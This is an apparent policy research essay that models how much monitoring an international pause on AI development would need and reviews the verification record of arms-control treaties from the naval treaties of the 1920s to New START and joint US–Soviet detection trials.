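| R | Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S | It keeps pausing while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country prefers a joint pause to a race, but would do best by cheating undetected. The threat to resume racing is believable because a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

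The agreement can hold if the countries can choose a level of monitoring, *m*, that satisfies both sides of this condition:

ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

Here *m* is the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, *w* is the response window in months, and η is what one unit of *m* costs each country. Gan sets η at 27, so monitoring at a rate of 0.1 a month would cost 2.7. The remaining term, ξ, measures how tempting it is to cheat:

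ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

The left side of the condition is about deterrence. If exposures come at random at an average rate of *m*, the chance that none comes within the window is e^(−mw). A cheater gets T in that case and R otherwise, and compliance is at least as good if

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Solving this for *m* gives ξ/w. The right side is about consent. A country that joins the agreement gains C − R, or 1.5, compared with racing, and will not pay more than that for monitoring. With a response window of 12 months:

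Minimum monitoring: 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.032 a month

Maximum monitoring: 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 a month

Monitoring at the minimum level would take 31 months on average to expose a secret programme, and would have only a 32 per cent chance of exposing it within the 12-month window. In the simple inspection game, a successful cheater gains 0.7 over cooperation and a detected one loses 1.5, so the expected gain from cheating falls to zero when the chance of detection is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, which is also 32 per cent.

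Meeting the condition does not guarantee an agreement. Even with adequate monitoring, if each country expects the other to race, both will race.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's example, if the follower cheats, the response window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. At the start this is 12 months, although the follower is only six months behind, because its progress slows as the gap closes. About 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the follower catches up.

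Both countries keep adding AI chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins later starts from the same level of capability but has more chips, so it catches up sooner. The leader's visible advantage has not changed, yet it has less time to respond. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and eventually the cost exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains:

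| Month in which cheating starts | Response window in months | Monitoring needed per month | Cost to each country | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | no |

The agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the window has fallen to the minimum of 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of about 3.4 months would be enough and the agreement could hold through month 31.8. The model stops there because too little of the 36-month pause is left for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than they have even on the first day.

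Speed matters as well as price. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the limit moves to month 10.9. A fixed standard for detection also becomes too slow as the pause continues. Finding a violation within ten months is good enough at the start, but by month 12 a cheater can catch up in 8.6 months.

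Gan finds that an agreement can last longer if it commits both countries to the same safety research, which makes cooperation safer and cheating less attractive. This extends the limit to month 25.5. The limit would fall to month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six, so a pause that also slowed this growth by restricting new chips should last longer. However, inspectors would then have to monitor the chips.

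### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls his inputs illustrative. He had no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring. He took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements. The date of 18.9 months depends on these choices, but the general result that growing computing power shortens the time for a response does not.

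That date depends heavily on the assumed risks of catastrophe. In the technical simulation behind the model, a race carries an 80 per cent risk, double what Gan assumes in the game. At that level, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but there is so little to gain from cooperating that the agreement lasts only 0.1 months.

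The follower in the main example is also unusually weak, with its own research equivalent to what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power could support. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, the two countries could not agree, though at half that cost an agreement could at least begin. The case with equal computing power is probably the better guide for rivals that both have large stocks of chips.

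Gan also assumes that the follower wins once it overtakes the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts in every field. So the follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then.

Even if all the inputs were right, a 32 per cent chance of detection would be an uncomfortable standard. It would deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan does, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection 68 per cent of the time. O'Neill reports that on a scale used by American intelligence in 1979, a detection chance of 10 to 50 per cent counted as "low" confidence, and only 90 per cent or more counted as "high". To reach 90 per cent within 12 months, Gan's countries would need about six times the minimum monitoring. This would cost each country 5.2, more than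 three times what it gains from the agreement. The most monitoring they would pay for at the start gives about a 49 per cent chance of detection.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the rival. Weissenberger distinguishes states that will comply anyway, states that will violate anyway and states that good monitoring can deter. Gan's threshold is designed for the third kind. Against a state determined to cheat, only the chance of catching it matters. Weissenberger also recommends a safety margin, because a monitor that aims for the exact threshold and slightly misjudges its rival's motives may deter nothing. Gan's countries have room for some margin at first, but none by month 18.9.

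His findings are also always true, so nobody restarts a race because of a false alarm. In practice, the leader might have to decide within months whether an ambiguous signal justified ending the pause, and would need fast follow-up access to do so.

The most important omission from Gan's model is the harm that being monitored does to a country's security. His η covers only resources such as equipment and staff, yet at the start of the pause these use up more than half of what each country gains from cooperating. Satellite images and inspectors' wages would hardly cost a great power that much, so his figure for resources may well be too high, in which case the agreement could last longer. Including the loss of secrets could easily reverse this. If the secrets each country gave away were worth as much to it as the resources in Gan's baseline, the total loss would double and exceed the gains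 from cooperating, so the agreement could not begin.

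## The record of arms-control treaties, and which of their assumptions cheap monitoring changes

Negotiators have argued for a century about the secrets a state gives up by letting itself be monitored. What they managed to limit depended heavily on how much each state could see without its rival's help.

### Warships and silos

After the First World War the great powers discussed limits on navies, armies and air forces, but agreed only on naval limits. The Washington and London naval treaties capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships, and they restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s without inspections. Drawing on British, French and American records, Coe and Vaynman explain this by how easy battleships were to observe. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were bound to notice it. The British Admiralty judged in 1932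 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns.

Small excesses in tonnage were harder to detect. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia stopped at Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. The Admiralty had already accepted that small excesses could go undetected, because large ones would be noticed. This standard is close to what American officials later called adequate verification.

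Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have removed some of this ambiguity by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this would have badly hurt their economies. Inspectors could also have checked for violations. Allied teams had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the supervision had worked.

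But Britain refused to have inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers mainly feared that if inspectors exposed this, France would stop believing the promise Britain had made at Locarno in 1925 to defend it against a German attack.

Satellites later made missile silos as easy to count as battleships. SALT I limited silos and submarine launch tubes, but not warheads, which satellites could not detect. Under SALT II, once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile. Each side could follow the other's flight tests with radars and ships, so it could apply the rule without knowing how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries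 kept to it until 1986 without inspections, as Morić and Korda point out in *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025).

In 1983, American satellites also found one of the clearest violations of the Cold War, a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. The United States needed no Soviet cooperation to find the radar, but getting rid of it took six years of argument and a new Soviet leadership, which admitted the breach in 1989.

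### Treaties that needed inspectors

The missiles covered by the 1987 INF treaty were smaller than those in silos and travelled on trucks, often at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology, radars and factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the officials concluded that the United States could not accept its own proposal.

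In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for permanent access to only one missile plant, a request that led to the post at Votkinsk. Soviet political leaders had also changed their minds. Memoirs and Politburo records show that they decided the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Soviet bases held much the same secrets as before, but the leaders now thought that revealing those secrets would matter less.

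The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later developed a missile that the treaty banned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, but much of the evidence was secret, so Russia could keep denying the violation.

START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, combined satellite monitoring with data exchanges, displays of new equipment and short-notice inspections. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Each bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts exposed its front end but kept the warheads under a shroud. The inspectors counted the bumps in the shroud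 and compared the total with the number of warheads declared for that missile.

This was a sample, since each side could make only ten such visits a year. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and the inspectors chose at random:

Chance of finding at least one: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = about 65 per cent

If the extra warheads were on one missile in 50, the chance of catching them would fall to about 18 per cent. New START inspectors therefore had a fair chance of catching a large violation but a poor chance of catching a small one. Russia also had an hour to lock down a base after the United States announced an inspection, and Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough to drive the mobile launchers away. Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on American Trident missiles might hide more warheads than the United States declared.

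American critics thought these rules were too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that they should have been at least as comprehensive as START's, which had allowed 28 short-notice visits a year, against 18 under New START. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* pointed out that American inspectors had more than twice as many sites to cover under START, so 28 visits then were equivalent to fewer than 14 for the smaller Russian force. One New START visit could also cover what had taken two visits under START. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) added that verification rules should serve to check compliance with the treaty's limits, not to collect more intelligence.

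The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited armies and air forces, which interwar diplomats had failed to do. Its limits covered only finished equipment, such as tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, between the Atlantic and the Urals, so negotiators avoided the old argument about conscripts and factories. States declared what they had and admitted inspectors at short notice. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. Western governments saw this but could not call it a violation. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023.

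### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute, in which Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, arose because seismologists could not always tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Earthquakes therefore tend to produce stronger surface waves for the same initial jolt, and many start deeper than anyone can drill. These differences are hard to detect in a faint recording from a distant station. In 1958, a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc experts estimated that even with about 170 monitoring posts, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would look like explosions of five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

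Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle these cases. The United States first demanded about 20 visits a year, then came down in stages to seven. Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy in December 1962 offering two or three, apparently because informal conversations had led him to think that Washington would accept that. The two sides also had not agreed on how large an area each team could search.

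Some arithmetic shows what the two numbers meant. Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random:

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the test site | Chance of catching at least one test in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 39% |
| 7 | 35% | 73% |

Better seismology could have replaced some of the inspections. If it had reduced the number of suspicious tremors from 20 to nine, three inspections would have been about as good as seven.

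The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of these negotiations, argues that whether such odds are adequate is a political judgement. People who distrusted the Soviet Union, or who wanted to go on testing, had reason to set the standard high, and they could keep it high even as instruments improved. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics becomes this difficult only because effective inspections usually expose a state's important secrets. If a state could open its sites safely, the other side's hawks would have nothing left to demand. Their argument fits Soviet behaviour in 1963 better than American. The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies, but many American opponents of a test ban wanted new warheads and would probably have opposed it however many inspections it allowed.

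The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without the other's help. Underground testing continued. Seismologists have since largely solved the problem of detecting underground explosions of a kiloton or more. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and more than 20 stations of the unfinished international monitoring network recorded it.

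The 1996 test-ban treaty still provides for inspections, which need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. None has taken place, because the treaty is not in force. The US Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The argument is now about explosions far smaller than any discussed in 1963. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to a complete ban, but gave no public evidence.

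### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. States must declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors visit both. Any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member state, declared or not, though none has ever done so. Only a three-quarters majority of the convention's executive council can stop such an inspection. The host can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, for example by covering equipment or turning off computers.

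The routine part of this system has worked well. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles. The inspectorate has done less well against states that lied. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the inspectorate's investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia has violated the convention by using chemical weapons to assassinate individuals.

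The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A chemical arsenal large enough to matter on a battlefield weighs hundreds of tonnes and requires recognisable ingredients, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a vial. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an illegal programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

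Negotiators spent six years drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials objected that inspections would not catch cheaters and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research. Cheap satellites solve neither problem, because a vaccine plant looks the same from outside whatever is being grown in it.

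### Iraqi palaces

Iraq in the 1990s is the best-documented case of a government that resisted inspectors because it took them for spies. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme from outside surveillance before the war. It kept most of its biological programme hidden until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

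The inspectors therefore needed to be able to go almost anywhere. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to contact people planning a coup. The sites that mattered most to the inspectors were also the most important to Saddam's survival. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he slept in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

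By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The US government took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence that the programmes were still running. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough permanently stationed inspectors could have proved they were not, and that Iraq would have allowed this if it had nothing else to protect. An American-led team settled the question only after an invasion had removed the regime. Its search shows that verification was technically possible, but not that any Iraqi government would have permitted it.

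### What cheaper monitoring has changed

The table lists what negotiators assumed about each kind of weapon or activity, and what has become of the assumption.

| Object of the agreement | Overturned | Weakened | Still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers (SALT, INF, START, New START) | Only a superpower can count another's silos | Counting mobile launchers takes inspectors | Nobody can count from above what stays in a tunnel or under a roof |
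| Warheads (START, New START) | None | Counting warheads takes a visit | The host has to uncover the missile, and telling a warhead from a decoy takes instruments close by |
| Nuclear tests (1963 and 1996 treaties) | Telling a kiloton-sized test from an earthquake takes many visits | Only governments have the data to judge | Very small or muffled tests may escape |
| Chemical work (1997 convention) | None | Outsiders cannot document an attack | Inspectors have to enter the plant and take samples |
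| Biological work (1972 convention) | None | Outsiders cannot find the buildings | The same equipment makes vaccines and weapons |
| Conventional forces (interwar talks, 1990 treaty) | A large army can gather at a border unseen by the public | Counting tanks takes inspectors | Civilian industry and reservists can become military strength, and images do not settle intentions |

Lower prices did not cause every change in the table. Monitoring of nuclear tests improved more because of better science and a shared network than because of cheaper instruments. Commercial satellites, and the phones that Syrians and Russians used to film events near them, mattered more for the changes in the rows on launchers, chemical attacks and armies.

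The second and third columns mostly concern objects in the open. The assumptions that still stand concern the inside of a building, a missile or a test tube. Interwar diplomats already thought they could count ships without access but needed access to check factories, and that distinction has held up surprisingly well.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, about six years after its last inspections. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States had also stopped sending them.

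The two countries can still watch each other's silos, bomber bases, mobile-missile garrisons and submarine ports by satellite, and they still announce missile launches to each other under a separate 1988 agreement. Morić and Korda emphasize a State Department finding from January 2025, nearly five years after the last inspection. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. This is good evidence that satellites and other intelligence can detect a large build-up of launchers. It is weaker evidence about warheads, since the department could not certify that Russia had stayed under 1,550 warheads all year and thought it might have gone slightly over. The department's analysts also started from years of inspections and declarations, which become more out of date every month.

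Each side has lost its count of the warheads on the other's individual missiles, the serial numbers that let it track a particular missile or bomber, and the commission where the two governments discussed complaints. General Kevin Chilton, then the commander of American nuclear forces, warned of such a loss during the 2010 ratification debate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes him as saying that without New START, "we would lose any transparency or right to inspect the Russian force structure".

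New START's ban on interfering with monitoring satellites has lapsed too, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* predicted. A similar clause survives in the 1974 treaty on the size of underground tests, but it protects only the monitoring of that treaty. Some senators had opposed New START because they wanted stricter verification. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon replied that without a treaty there would be no inspections and less protection for the satellites. Either side could now exploit the gap by putting covers over its silos, without shooting down a satellite.

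Accounts differ on what has replaced New START's limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep them for another year if the United States did the same. In February 2026 Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow says it never received an answer to its offer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relays the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman called the absence of limits "extremely dangerous".

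The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits, dates or verification rules (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The United States wants China to be part of any new agreement. China, which has more than 600 warheads, insists that the United States and Russia, with over 5,000 each, make substantial cuts first (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). Russia also wants British and French weapons to count. Governments are disclosing less even though satellites are better than ever, and France announced in March that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

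### Satellites and displays in place of inspectors

Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, propose restoring the limits without inspectors through what they call *cooperative technical means*. Besides not interfering with the other side's satellites, the monitored state would display its weapons in their view at agreed times.

The two countries would first return to New START's limits, data exchanges and notifications. The monitor would then choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door while a satellite passed overhead. To let the monitor check warheads, the host would uncover the front of a chosen missile outdoors. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large painted codes, which launcher crews could remove before going on patrol. The host might also lay heavy chains or compacted sand across the roads to warhead storage sites.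 Radar satellites can detect very small changes in the ground between two passes, so a truck would leave a trace even if no satellite was overhead at the time.

The technical case for satellite monitoring is strong for launchers. Loading a large Russian missile into a silo takes about 12 hours, according to a 2000 Sandia National Laboratories study cited by Morić and Korda. The cranes and trucks are visible in images with a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, and an open silo door is visible at 1.2 to 2.5 metres. Commercial satellites already take sharper images than this and pass overhead often enough to catch the loading.

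Looking inside the silo is harder. In commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the tubes of a submarine held missiles or protective seals. American spy satellites can probably achieve 10 centimetres, judging by a picture of an Iranian launch site that Donald Trump published in 2019. Russia is thought to have fewer and less capable optical satellites, so the United States might be able to check a display that Russia could not. Painting the missiles distinctive colours or lighting the silos would narrow this difference.

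A satellite also cannot distinguish a warhead from a dummy. Morić and Korda answer that a host has little reason to display more warheads than it has, so a display still sets an upper limit for that missile. They add that displays disturb a base less than a visiting team does, so more could be held. In the earlier example, with extra warheads on a tenth of the missiles, replacing ten visits with 30 displays would raise the chance of finding at least one of those missiles from 65 to about 96 per cent. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that cloud leaves optical satellites with a usable view 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, 30 successful displays at random times would take about 100 attempts. The host could wait for a clear morning, but that would give it longer to remove the extra warheads.

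Some weapons would fall outside the scheme or strain it. Restrictions on storage sites would affect Russia more, because it has 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States has about 200. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) points to fast manoeuvring missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The brief gives no sources and overstates how far such weapons escaped New START, which did cover Russia's Avangard glider because it is launched on a long-range missile. But displaying a dual-use missile would not show which kind of warhead it would carry in a crisis, and the software that links sensors to commanders cannot be photographed.

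Morić and Korda also argue that inspections seldom uncover violations, and that a refusal to cooperate is a better warning. Iraq is a reason for caution, because a state may refuse for reasons unconnected with the treaty. Displays would at least give it fewer such reasons, since a satellite can't recruit generals or enter rooms the treaty doesn't cover.

A more serious difficulty is that Russia stopped the notifications and data exchanges as well as the inspections. The new scheme requires these exchanges and notifications, which involve no foreigners on Russian soil. The scheme might still suit Putin, who complained that the West was trying to get at Russia's nuclear sites and later offered to keep the numerical limits without inspections. But the United States did not take up the offer, and its stated reason for wanting a different agreement is China, which would remain an obstacle even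 if satellites replaced every inspector.

### Monitoring and political will

Coe and Vaynman make the best historical case that monitoring determines whether states agree to limit arms. Between the wars, the same governments at the same conferences limited the weapons they could count from outside but failed to limit the others. A general lack of will cannot explain that difference, although the powers may also have limited battleships because they cared more about their cost.

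Their Cold War comparison is less clear-cut. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. A few years later SALT I succeeded without inspections, and Coe and Vaynman credit the improvement in satellites. But American photographic satellites had been flying since 1960, and the balance of missiles had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have made that lead permanent. By 1969 the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. President Lyndon Johnson's letter to the Soviet premier in January 1967, which Perkovich treats as the start of the process, was about the "colossal costs" of a race that would leave neither side safer. Satellites did not create that worry, but they let the two governments act on it without inspectors.

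Political will sometimes produced the monitoring too. From about 1960 the United States paid for a worldwide network of seismographs and a large research programme, mainly because negotiators could not tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the instruments came first just because good seismology and test-ban treaties arrived together.

Other cases show that states can agree without much monitoring. They banned biological weapons in 1972 with no means of checking compliance. The United States had given up its own programme three years earlier, partly because it saw little military use for such weapons. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads had no verification rules of its own and relied on START's. Good monitoring also does not guarantee that a treaty will last. Perkovich notes that Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States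 withdrew in 2002, and that Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement when the first Trump administration abandoned it. In both cases American leaders objected to the terms.

Perkovich thinks that political relations and arms control strengthen each other, and that the main obstacle now is domestic, because leaders expect to lose more at home from a compromise than they would gain abroad. The record supports him on whether governments negotiate, and supports Coe and Vaynman on what those governments can then limit. The INF treaty needed both political will and monitoring technology, since Soviet leaders had to accept inspections before an X-ray machine at Votkinsk could be useful. Cheaper monitoring should therefore help most where governments already want a limit but cannot check it. That was the case for truck-mounted missiles in the early 1980s, but not when the United States and Russia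 failed to extend New START's limits, which they had monitored for 15 years.

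## Joint trials in which rivals tested monitoring together

Governments that want an arms limit but doubt they can verify it sometimes test the monitoring first. In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists set up instruments near each other's nuclear test sites and measured a live warhead. In the same decade, specialists from many countries practised running a worldwide seismic network. Later teams tried to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works.

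### Seismographs beside two nuclear test sites

In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed to place seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. The Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) called the Soviet approval "unprecedented". Seismologists from three American universities opened the first station in Kazakhstan that July with portable equipment. By early November workers had finished three permanent sites, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987). Each had a borehole 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, where there is less noise than at the surface. American foundations paid most of the American costs.

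The stations recorded background noise and how well the local rock carries seismic waves. This affected a serious accusation. American officials had said that some Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty, but they were judging Soviet explosions partly by experience in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the signal. Seismologists later put the difference between the two sites at about 0.4 of a magnitude unit. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in an explosion's power, so:

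Apparent power ÷ true power = 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.75) = about 3.4

An analyst using the Nevada formula would therefore mistake a permitted Soviet test of 150 kilotons for one of about 510.

The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing when the project began, so the scientists set off their own explosions. Cochran recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that in 1987 they detonated 10 and 20 tons of chemical explosive next to the Soviet test site while three US congressmen and a group of reporters watched. A few days later, the Soviet hosts took the visitors to see the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. The matching stations in Nevada opened in April 1988, about a year late.

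Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, credit the project with restarting stalled talks and showing that the accusations about Soviet tests were wrong. This is probably too much credit, since the CIA had already lowered its estimates of Soviet tests in early 1986, before the first station opened. The two governments also ran their own Joint Verification Experiment in August and September 1988, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site with seismographs and a buried cable. That experiment contributed directly to the 1990 verification rules, which allowed the 1974 treaty to enter into force. But the private project had by then shown that foreign scientists could work beside a Soviet test site for two years without obvious harm to Soviet security.

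### A detector above a Soviet warhead

Thomas Cochran of the NRDC and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, next turned to warships. Nuclear cruise missiles at sea were holding up the START negotiations, partly because they often look identical to conventional ones. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy anchored the cruiser Slava off Yalta with a nuclear missile in one of its 16 launch tubes and let American and Soviet teams try seven detectors on it. Cochran reports that Gorbachev overruled strenuous objections from the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory.

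Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that measures energy precisely can identify them. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, counted 393 gamma rays a second above the loaded launch tube, 36 above the empty one beside it and 11 on the open deck. The total count alone was not a reliable sign of a warhead, because the natural background varied by a factor of about two around the ship, but the gamma-ray energies showed that uranium-235 and plutonium-239 were present.

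| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma-ray detector | About 70 cm from the warhead | Identified uranium and plutonium, and could probably have done so from 4 m |
| Soviet neutron detectors on helicopters | Flying past at 50 to 100 m | Detected the warhead from about 70 m |
| Soviet gamma-ray detector on a truck | On a ship alongside | Detected the ship's slightly radioactive steel but not the warhead |
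| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Detected nothing, though its operators said it had worked from 12 m in port |

Three other portable detectors added little. The helicopter system, called Sovietnik in *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009), was the surprise. Soviet scientists later told Cochran that their navy had used it to count warheads on the decks of American ships, so this supposedly cooperative measure had also been used for spying.

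All these detectors were passive, so they measured only the radiation that the warhead itself emitted. Shielding could defeat them, and the Slava's launch tubes had room for some, although inspectors might have noticed it. An active detector fires neutrons or gamma rays at an object and detects the neutrons that uranium or plutonium emits in response. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026), which discusses how to prove that a satellite carries a warhead, calls this approach more reliable.

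The trial also showed how hard it is for a host to control what visitors learn. The Soviet side allowed the Americans ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer enforced the limit, but the Americans collected 24 minutes of data by adding set-up and calibration periods. Fetter and colleagues concluded that such measurements would not reveal details of the warhead's design, but they did find traces of uranium-232, which showed that the Soviet Union had enriched uranium recovered from reactors. Cochran writes that Russian weapons laboratories later disputed the conclusion about design. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore laboratory had compared the published data with a library of American designs and reportedly worked out the general type of the warhead. Cochran thought this harmless, but it is an early example of analysts learning more from data than its owner expected.

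Cochran then told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, that Moscow might store its ships' short-range nuclear weapons ashore if Washington did the same. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, writing that it did not fit naval procedures, that reloading the weapons in a crisis could alarm others, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove these weapons from surface ships. Both countries did so without a treaty or joint inspections, so the lack of verification was evidently not the decisive obstacle.

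### Twenty years of practice with a global network

The Group of Scientific Experts worked much more slowly. A disarmament conference in Geneva created it in July 1976, after two Swedish researchers argued that occasional meetings of seismologists were making no progress. Members from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries planned and tested a network that could monitor a ban on all nuclear tests.

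In the first worldwide test, from October to December 1984, seismologists measured when waves arrived at their stations and how strong they were. They sent these short summaries over a network that weather services used. The second test, in 1991, added the full recordings, which contained far more data (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). Thirty-four countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days to centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington.

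The second test exposed many faults. About 20 per cent of 65,000 reported signals arrived late, and analysts left more than half unlinked to any event, according to the progress report of the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Only about 40 per cent of the events on the final list were reported by all four centres, although they were working on the same problem. Half the stations were in or around Europe, so the network picked up many small quarry blasts there and missed comparable events elsewhere. The group had also not yet studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes, which is what a test-ban treaty needs most.

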